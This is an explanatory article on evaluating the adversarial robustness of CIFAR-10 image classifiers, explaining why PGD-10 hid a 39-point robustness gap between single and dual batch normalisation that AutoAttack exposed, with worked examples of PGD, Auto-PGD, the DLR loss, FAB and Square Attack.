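# Why PGD-10 can hide robustness differences between batch-normalisation variants that AutoAttack exposes

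## What do adversarial robustness, PGD-10 and batch normalisation mean?

An attack on an image classifier is a computer search for tiny image changes that cause a wrong answer. Two classifiers can have nearly the same accuracy under one attack and very different accuracy under another. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported two networks that scored within two points of each other under an attack called PGD-10 but 39 points apart under a stronger test called AutoAttack. Both were tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

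Both networks had the same architecture and the same training images. They differed only in their batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the familiar example of a panda picture that a network labels correctly and a second picture that looks identical to the human eye but gets a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by maximising a network's prediction error. They also found that the same change can mislead a second network trained on different images.

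For CIFAR-10, a "slight" change usually means one that alters no pixel value by more than a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget and written ε. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so they discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8 steps on this scale. In symbols, the attacker adds a perturbation δ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where the maximum norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry.

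The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays correct. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) pointed out that at ε = 0.5, half the range, an attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey square, and no classifier can then do better than guess. They concede that real attackers need not respect a per-pixel cap, but defend it on the grounds that a network that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

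Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole network, including its parameters, and can calculate how the output responds to each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the network, or prepare images on a substitute network and hope they also fool the target. Black-box attacks are usually weaker. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 50.0% accuracy against a seven-step white-box attack, and 64.2% when the same attack prepared its images on an independently trained copy. PGD-10, as used here, is a white-box attack.

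### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The quantity of interest is the share of test images that no allowed perturbation can break:

$$R_{\text{true}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\,\big]$$

Here $f$ returns the predicted class, $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its correct class, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Nobody can check this by testing every allowed image, because there are too many. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all, and at ε = 8/255 each number can take up to 17 values. The number of allowed images around a single photograph can therefore have about 3,780 digits. There is no general shortcut either, because the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, according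 to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust classifiers.

So researchers attack each test image and count how many the network still classifies correctly. That count, as a share, is the robust accuracy under the attack. Its meaning is lopsided. When an attack succeeds, it produces an actual image within the budget, and anyone can feed that image to the network and see the wrong label. When it fails, there may be no adversarial example, or there may be thousands that the search missed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound:

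$$R_{\text{true}} \le R_{\text{attack}}, \qquad \text{overestimate} = R_{\text{attack}} - R_{\text{true}}$$

Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network against attacks with increasing numbers of steps. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. All three attack figures are valid upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy, and the lowest is the most informative because it is the tightest.

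Equal scores under one attack are therefore weak evidence that two networks are equally robust. Both could score 50% while their true robust accuracies were 48% and 5%, if the attack overestimated the first slightly and the second greatly. Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify a given image. Croce and colleagues leave these methods out of their benchmark because the bounds are often far below the true value.

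### Logits and cross-entropy

To search efficiently, a white-box attack needs a number that measures how close the network is to making a mistake. The network's last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class $y$:

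$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

A confident correct answer gives a loss near zero. The attack is designed to flip the prediction by raising the loss, though a higher loss doesn't guarantee a flip.

A higher loss usually goes with a wrong prediction, but not always. In an invented example with three classes, the first of them correct, logits of 2.0, 2.2 and 0 give a loss of 0.86, and the network is wrong because the second class has the top score. Logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 give a higher loss, 1.00, but the network is still right. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe the loss as a surrogate because the attacker wants an error but maximises the loss, which tends to produce one.

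### Projected gradient descent, one pixel at a time

PGD developed from an attack that takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is a list of how steeply the loss rises or falls as each pixel value is raised. They kept only the signs and moved every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the best possible move if the loss is a linear function of the image. Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to the loss eight levels away.

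Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. With step size η, the update for the maximum-per-pixel norm is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \eta \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π returns the image to the allowed set. For this norm it amounts to clipping: any value more than ε from the original goes back to the nearest permitted value, and the result must also stay between black and white. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss. In effect it climbs.)

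With ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255, a pixel value of 120 on the 0–255 scale may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A random start might place it at 123.

| Step | Sign of gradient | Value after the move | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 3 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 4 | + | 130 | 128 |
| 5 | − | 126 | 126 |
| 6 | + | 128 | 128 |

The sign flips at step 5 because the other 3,071 values have also been moving, and the best direction for this one depends on their current values. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, so a value that barely affects the loss moves two levels, just like one that affects it greatly. A value stays where it is only if its gradient is exactly zero.

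With these settings, a pixel needs four steps to move from its original value to the edge of the budget and eight to move from one edge to the other. A pixel that starts at the wrong edge therefore has two of its ten steps to spare, provided the gradient points the right way throughout.

### What the "10" fixes

The 10 in PGD-10 is the number of steps. The name doesn't specify the loss, the step size, the starting point, the number of restarts, or whether the attacker wants any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack).

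Many of these choices for CIFAR-10 trace back to *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which compared training recipes under common conditions. Its PGD-10 is untargeted and has a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and five restarts in evaluation. A restart repeats the whole search, normally from a new random point within the budget, and an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. Zhang and colleagues use these settings unless they specify their own.

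Other papers use the same kind of label for a different attack. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, used ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. Their PGD attack targets one randomly chosen wrong class, with a budget of 16/255 and a step size of 1/255. Ten steps can move a pixel by at most 10 levels, which is too few to cover the permitted range of 33 levels. They ran the attack for up to 2,000 steps.

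Restarts also affect the measured accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps from one random start, 90.4% under 40 steps from twenty starts, and 89.3% under 100 steps from twenty starts. These differences are modest, and PGD measures this network's robustness fairly well. Changing the settings affects some networks more than others, so comparing two networks under the same settings can be misleading.

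### Classical and hybrid adversarial training

PGD also serves as a training tool. Mądry and colleagues formulated classical adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network's parameters θ so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so PGD approximates the solution. Each training step runs PGD on the current batch of images, then updates the network using only the attacked versions.

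This costs accuracy on clean images, meaning those nobody has attacked. One ImageNet network fell from 81.7% to 78.2% when Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained it on adversarial images only, with a budget of just 4/255. Hybrid adversarial training keeps the clean images in the mix:

$$L_{\text{hybrid}} = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

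The weight α sets the balance. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this form with their one-step attack and set α to 0.5. They said this first guess worked well enough that they saw no need to try others. Xie and Yuille later used the same value, as did Zhang and colleagues for the networks in the puzzle.

Zhang and colleagues also generated their training images with ten PGD steps of size 2/255, so their PGD-10 evaluation closely repeats the attack used in training. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on such a test alone, because a network can learn to resist one attack without becoming robust to others.

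### Batch normalisation

Inside a convolutional network, each layer turns its input into a stack of feature maps, or channels, each recording how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed rescaling these features between layers to make training faster and more stable, and matched a leading image classifier with 14 times fewer training steps. For a feature value $h$ in a given channel, the layer calculates

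$$\hat{h} = \frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}}, \qquad h' = \gamma\,\hat{h} + \beta$$

where $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Four numbers per channel do the work, and they come in two pairs of quite different origin.

The mean μ and standard deviation σ are the normalisation statistics. The network computes them from the data passing through it and uses them to bring the channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scale γ and offset β are the affine parameters, which the network learns by gradient descent like its other weights. Ioffe and Szegedy added them because forcing every channel into the same range would limit what a layer can represent. If γ = σ and β = μ, the layer returns its input unchanged.

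During training, the statistics μ and σ come from the current mini-batch, the group of images (often 128) that the network processes together, so the output for one image depends on the others in its group. This dependence would be undesirable at test time, so the layer then uses fixed values averaged over training. Everything in the formula except the input $h$ is then constant, and the layer reduces to $h' = ah + b$, with $a = \gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}$ and $b = \beta - a\mu$. Changing a statistic can therefore have the same effect on a finished network as changing an affine parameter, even though the two changes arise in different ways.

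Adversarial training also requires choosing which statistics to use while generating the attacked images. Pang and colleagues tried both options on six architectures. Fixed statistics raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed PGD-10 accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so the effect of this choice is too small to explain a gap of 39 points.

### Single BN and dual BN

Hybrid training sends two kinds of image through the same layers. With single BN, one set of batch-normalisation layers handles both, and the statistics describe the mixture. Suppose, to take made-up values, that a channel has mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.5 on clean images, and 2.4 and 0.7 on adversarial ones. An equal mixture has mean 2.2 and variance

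$$\frac{0.5^2+0.7^2}{2} + \frac{(2.4-2.0)^2}{4} = 0.41,$$

a standard deviation of 0.64. After normalisation the average clean feature sits at −0.31 and the average adversarial one at +0.31, where separate statistics would have put both at zero. One γ and one β must then suit both groups.

Dual BN uses separate batch-normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images. Each set of layers has its own statistics and affine parameters, but both kinds of image pass through the same convolutional filters. In one of the networks that Xie and colleagues trained, the extra layers increased the number of parameters by only about 0.5%.

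The design has served two opposite aims. Xie and colleagues used it to improve accuracy on clean images, not robustness to attack. Their method, AdvProp, uses adversarial images as extra training data. For each clean mini-batch, it generates an attacked copy using the auxiliary (adversarial) layers. It then passes the clean images through the main layers and the attacked ones through the auxiliary layers, and updates the network on the sum of the two losses. The attack budgets were small, from 1/255 to 4/255. The accuracy of a large ImageNet classifier rose from 84.5% to 85.2%.

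Xie and Yuille wanted to improve robustness. They found that hybrid training with single BN produced much less robust ImageNet networks than classical training, which leaves out the clean images and raised robust accuracy by 18.3 points under their 2,000-step attack. They hypothesised that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains and suspected that mixing their statistics caused the problem, so they gave each kind of image its own BN layers and called this "mixture BN". Their argument was only about the statistics, but the change also duplicated the affine parameters, so an improvement from dual BN does not by itself show whether the separate statistics or the separate affine parameters were responsible.

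Information about which images have been attacked is available during training but not at test time, so one set of layers has to be chosen for all test images. AdvProp drops the auxiliary layers and keeps the main ones. Xie and Yuille measured each set separately. With the clean set, their network nearly matched the clean accuracy of one trained only on clean images, and with the adversarial set it nearly matched the robust accuracy of classical training. A dual-BN network therefore has two robust accuracies, one for each set, and a white-box attack must calculate its gradients through the set used for classification. The near-tie under PGD-10 is between single BN and the adversarial set.

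## What does AutoAttack do that PGD-10 does not?

PGD-10 looks for an adversarial example in one way, by taking ten fixed-size steps up the cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack runs four searches and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein assembled it in 2020, after stronger attacks had broken many published defences. They fixed every setting in advance so that nobody would have to tune the attack for each new network.

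| Search | Goal | Largest budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raise the cross-entropy loss | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Push the image towards each of nine wrong classes | 9 × 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | Find the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Shrink the correct class's lead by random trial | 5,000 queries |

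AutoAttack runs the searches in this order, and each one receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, *Less is More?*, 2025). An image that withstands all of them goes through 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries, compared with ten steps in PGD-10, or fifty with five restarts.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein identified three weaknesses in ordinary PGD. The result depends heavily on the step size, and no single value suits every network. The loss tends to level off after a few steps, so a longer run adds little. PGD also does not adjust to whether the loss is still rising.

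Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel from one edge of the permitted range to the other. At the usual budget of 8/255, that distance is 16 levels, which takes PGD-10 eight steps. Auto-PGD's large early steps explore the range, and smaller steps later refine the best candidate.

Each update begins with an ordinary PGD step to a provisional image $u$, then mixes in some of the previous movement, which is called momentum:

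$$u^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)$$

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t)} + 0.75\,(u^{(t+1)}-x^{(t)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(t)}-x^{(t-1)})\big)$$

A pixel with an original value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. If it was 121 one step ago, is 122 now, and has a positive gradient, a step of 16 takes it to 138, and clipping brings it back to 128. The update then sets it to 122 + 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 = 126.75.

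At set checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve the step. The first comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
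- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search continues from the image with the highest loss found so far. At ε = 8/255, the step size cannot fall to 2/255, the fixed step size of PGD-10, before iteration 57. The first checkpoint comes after at least twice as many iterations as PGD-10 runs in total.

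Auto-PGD's better step control gives a consistent but small gain. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD, using three step sizes with and without momentum, on 43 networks. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the version of PGD that was most often the strongest. Replacing the cross-entropy loss in Auto-PGD with another loss lowered the average to 48.53%, a drop several times larger than the one from better step control.

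### The difference-of-logits ratio

That other loss is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR. Write $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)} \ge \dots$ for the logits in descending order, and $z_y$ for the logit of the correct class. Then

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The denominator measures how spread out the top logits are, and dividing by it makes the loss independent of the logits' scale.

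Consider four classes with logits (10, 4, 2, 0), the first class being correct. The DLR is −(10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = −0.75. Now multiply every logit by 20, which gives (200, 80, 40, 0). The ranking of the classes stays the same for every possible image, so the network makes exactly the same decisions and has exactly the same adversarial examples. The DLR is −120/160, again −0.75. The cross-entropy behaves quite differently:

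| | Logits (10, 4, 2, 0) | Logits (200, 80, 40, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the second class | about e⁻⁶, or 0.0025 | about e⁻¹²⁰, or 10⁻⁵² |
| Cross-entropy | 0.0029 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic |
| DLR | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Networks usually calculate with 32-bit numbers, and the smallest positive number in that format is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores e⁻¹²⁰ as zero, along with the even smaller probabilities of the other two classes, and stores the probability of the correct class as exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

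$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Every coefficient in it is now zero, so the gradient is zero too. PGD then leaves the image at its starting point, whether it runs for ten steps or a thousand.

This has happened with a published defence, a CIFAR-10 network trained with a new loss instead of adversarial images. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, attacked it at ε = 8/255 using PGD on the cross-entropy, which left it with 90.2% robust accuracy. After they divided the logits by a million, which changes no prediction, the same attack left 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step.

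The DLR also matches the attacker's goal more closely than cross-entropy does, because it is positive only when the network is wrong. In the earlier three-class example, the correct prediction had the higher cross-entropy, but its DLR is −0.5, compared with +0.09 for the wrong prediction.

The denominator includes the third-largest logit because dividing by $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$ would give every correctly classified image a loss of exactly −1, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. With the third logit, the loss rises as the second-largest logit approaches the correct class's logit. For example, logits of (7, 6, 2, 0) give a loss of $-(7-6)/(7-2) = -0.2$.

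AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which aims at one chosen wrong class $t$ at a time:

$$\text{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The fourth logit prevents the same problem when the target is the third-ranked class. For logits of (10, 4, 2, 0), the three possible targets give losses of −6/9, −8/9 and −10/9.

The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 covers every wrong class. Croce and Hein compared it with five restarts of the untargeted form on 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The targeted form gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of the networks. Part of that advantage may come from taking more steps, since nine runs use 900 steps and five restarts use 500.

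### FAB and Square Attack

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, whereas PGD raises the loss within a fixed budget ε. FAB compares the size of the change with ε only afterwards, so one run gives a robust accuracy for every budget.

The boundary between the correct class and a wrong class $t$ is the set of images on which their logits are equal. FAB treats the network as linear around the current image and estimates the distance to that boundary. For the maximum-per-pixel norm, the distance is

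$$d = \frac{|z_t - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y\|_1}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries. Suppose the logits differ by 6 and the sum in the denominator is 300, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated distance is 0.02, or about 5/255, which is inside the usual budget. Multiplying the logits by 20 turns this into 120/6,000, the same distance. FAB therefore has no trouble with the scale of the logits, and it reduced the network that kept 90.2% under PGD to 0.3%.

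Each FAB step finds the points on the estimated boundary nearest to the current image and to the original. It takes a weighted average of these two points to keep the search close to the original, and goes slightly past the boundary. If the network misclassifies the result, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and repeats the step. The search follows the boundary towards smaller changes to the image, and the user does not have to choose a step size.

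*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a black-box attack that needs only the class scores the network returns for each query. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in a stripe by +ε or −ε at random. It then picks a random square and, for each of the three colours, sets the shift across the whole square to +ε or −ε. It keeps the change only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class shrinks, and it stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image.

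The squares shrink as the attack proceeds, from 29 pixels a side to 4 over the 5,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 image with AutoAttack's settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because they suit the way convolutional filters process an image. They keep the change to every pixel at the edge of the budget because successful perturbations usually lie there. A zero or misleading gradient does not affect this attack.

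### Counting the worst case

AutoAttack combines the four results image by image. Take ten invented images, all of which the network classifies correctly before any attack:

| Search | Images it breaks | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 50% |
| FAB | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 60% |
| Square Attack | 1, 7 | 80% |
| Any of the four | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 30% |

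The strongest single search leaves five images standing, but only images 8, 9 and 10 withstand all four. Square Attack is the weakest search here and still lowers the total, because it breaks an image that the others miss. In symbols, let $r_{a,i}$ be 1 if the network still classifies image $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. Then

$$R_{\text{true}} \le R_{\text{AA}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min_a r_{a,i} \le \min_a R_a$$

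The result is still an upper bound, as with a single attack, and adding another attack can only tighten it.

The combination often gains little over the best single search. When Croce and Hein combined the four searches against one CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy fell to 59.53%, while the targeted DLR search alone left 59.54%. The combination matters more when some of the searches fail. Another network has a deliberately discontinuous output, which makes gradients unhelpful. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, the two Auto-PGD searches left 39.99% and 32.34% accuracy, Square Attack left 20.44%, and all four together left 18.50%.

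### The test on 49 published networks

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers on defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of them. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than the original evaluation, which used a version of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

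The published figures came from whichever attack each paper used, so these reductions do not directly measure the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack. The scores of the separate searches are more informative because they come from the same networks under fixed settings. Two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 illustrate the range. Mądry and colleagues trained one, which is public, with classical adversarial training, and Zhang and Xu (2020) trained the other with adversarial interpolation training.

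| | Mądry and colleagues | Zhang and Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.14% | 90.25% |
| Robust accuracy in the original paper | 47.04% | 68.7% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 44.75% | 71.40% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 44.28% | 37.54% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 38.99% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 66.88% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 36.45% |

Zhang and Xu's network led by almost 22 points in the published figures but trailed by more than 7 under AutoAttack. It lost 32 points while the other network lost 3, so readers could not have corrected the published figures by subtracting the same amount from each to allow for a weak attack.

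On the first network, the three gradient-based attacks agreed to within half a point, and Square Attack was clearly weaker, as expected of an attack that uses no gradients. On the second, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 71.40%, higher than the figure in the original paper, so a hundred steps with an adaptive step size did not expose the weakness. The untargeted DLR loss, with five restarts, lowered accuracy to 49.40%, and targeting each wrong class lowered it to 37.54%. Square Attack also did better than the cross-entropy attack, even without gradients.

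The same change of loss did not strengthen the attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues, where untargeted DLR left accuracy at 46.03%, slightly higher than cross-entropy did. Accuracy under a cross-entropy attack is therefore an adequate estimate of robustness for some networks but a very poor one for others, and a single such score is not enough to tell which.

Targeted DLR was the most dependable attack across all 49 networks. It improved on the published figure in 45 cases, against 39 for FAB, 21 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, whereas FAB was up to 59 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy up to 89. Square Attack was useful on MNIST, where it improved on the published figure for all nine networks.

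### What the extra computation buys

AutoAttack costs far more than PGD-10. Ten PGD steps need ten forward passes through the network and ten backward passes to calculate gradients. Melis and colleagues counted an average of nearly 6,700 passes per image when AutoAttack ran on a strong CIFAR-10 network. They added the four searches one at a time, using 1,000 test images at ε = 8/255, and compared ordinary robust networks with one whose defence works by disrupting gradients:

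| Searches included | Ordinary network: attack success | Time | Gradient-disrupting network: attack success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 74 s | 64.3% | 22 s |
| … and targeted DLR | 32.2% | 556 s | 75.6% | 193 s |
| … and FAB | 32.2% | 1,258 s | 75.6% | 359 s |
| … and Square Attack | 32.2% | 2,449 s | 86.5% | 672 s |

On the ordinary network, FAB and Square Attack took more than three quarters of the time and broke no additional inputs. The results on two other ordinary networks were almost the same. Melis and colleagues conclude that these two attacks are not worth the time they take on networks of this kind. That is reasonable if the evaluator already knows what kind of network it is, but nobody knows that for a new training method. On the gradient-disrupting network, Square Attack raised the success rate by 11 points.

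*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a reduced version of AutoAttack, citing limited computing resources. It omits FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. It argues that vulnerable images are usually misclassified within a few steps and that more steps seldom change the result for robust ones. The measured robust accuracies are still upper bounds for the images tested, but they may be looser than those from full AutoAttack. Sampling only 2,500 images also adds a standard error of up to one percentage point.

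A more promising saving is to improve the untargeted search, since targeting nine classes takes nine runs. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, use the cross-entropy to initialise Auto-PGD and then switch to the untargeted DLR loss. Their best version, A+, adds a few early steps that push the image away from the class ranked tenth. On a large CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 they measured:

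| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| Auto-PGD with untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy start, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| Version A+ | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

Version A+ came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in a seventh of the time. The reverse order, DLR first and cross-entropy afterwards, left 69.55%, so the order matters. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found the same pattern on other datasets, including CIFAR-100, where A+ left 38.94% and the targeted attack 38.81%. But on all their networks, ordinary untargeted DLR was already within about 2 points of the targeted attack. That gap was 12 points on the network of Zhang and Xu, and A+ has not yet been shown to work on a network with such a large gap.

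*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) tries to beat AutoAttack with an ensemble assembled by a program. Starting from an empty ensemble, the program repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per extra step. Liu, Peng and Tang built one ensemble for each of two norms, using older networks and at most 1,000 steps in all, and tested them on 45 leading defences. In 29 cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the lowest then known. Most of the gains were tiny. On the 20 CIFAR-10 networks with a per-pixel budget, the new ensemble's figure was never as much as half a percentage point below AutoAttack's. So for strong, conventionally trained networks, AutoAttack's figure was already close to what a differently built ensemble could achieve.

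In the same paper, Liu and colleagues built another ensemble specifically for the leading CIFAR-10 network and reported a robust accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under their general ensemble. This specialised ensemble consists of familiar attacks with 126 to 250 steps each, and nothing in its composition explains the 20-point drop. The result would need independent replication before anyone relied on it.

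Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a program that fits an attack to each defence by trying different algorithms, settings and losses. It can also remove or replace parts of the network that obstruct the gradient. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack's fixed ensemble. On the other 14, it was about as strong and typically twice as fast.

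*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison of individual attacks. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each limited to 2,000 passes per image. An attack scores 100% if it always finds a change as small as the smallest found by any attack. With a per-pixel limit on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted forms of Auto-PGD came first, with 97.6% and 97.5%. Plain PGD came fourth and took less than half as long as Auto-PGD, but it was allowed about a thousand steps, compared with ten for PGD-10. A one-step attack scored 62.9%.

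Implementations of the same attack can differ in strength. Cinà and colleagues found that the version of Auto-PGD in one popular library scored 77.5% on the same CIFAR-10 test, 20 points below the original code. On ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% with the cross-entropy loss, while another library's version scored 97% with the DLR loss.

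## How large a difference between single and dual batch normalisation does PGD-10 hide?

At the usual budget of 8/255, single BN and dual BN differ by 1.58 percentage points under PGD-10 and by 39.16 under AutoAttack. At 16/255, the differences are 1.81 and 22.66 points. These figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who studied why dual BN helps hybrid training. They used both attacks in almost every experiment, so readers can check what they would have concluded from PGD-10 alone.

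### The networks and the tests

The main experiments use CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. Each network trained for 110 epochs (passes through the training images) with equal loss weights and ten-step PGD.

| Budget | Network | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Drop from PGD-10 to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Single BN | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% | 42.72 |
| 8/255 | Dual BN, adversarial set | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% | 5.14 |
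| 8/255 | Dual BN, clean set | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.22 |
| 16/255 | Single BN | 93.70% | 29.86% | 0.48% | 29.38 |
| 16/255 | Dual BN, adversarial set | 61.84% | 31.67% | 23.14% | 8.53 |
| 16/255 | Dual BN, clean set | 94.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00 |

The AutoAttack score of dual BN at 16/255 is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues give it as 23.14% in two tables and 22.51% in five others, with the same clean and PGD-10 accuracy each time, and don't explain the difference. The lower figure would reduce the gap from 22.66 points to 22.03.

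At 8/255, the single-BN network correctly classified 4,975 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images after PGD-10 and 703 after AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore found adversarial examples for at least 4,272 images on which PGD-10 had failed, compared with at least 514 for the dual-BN network.

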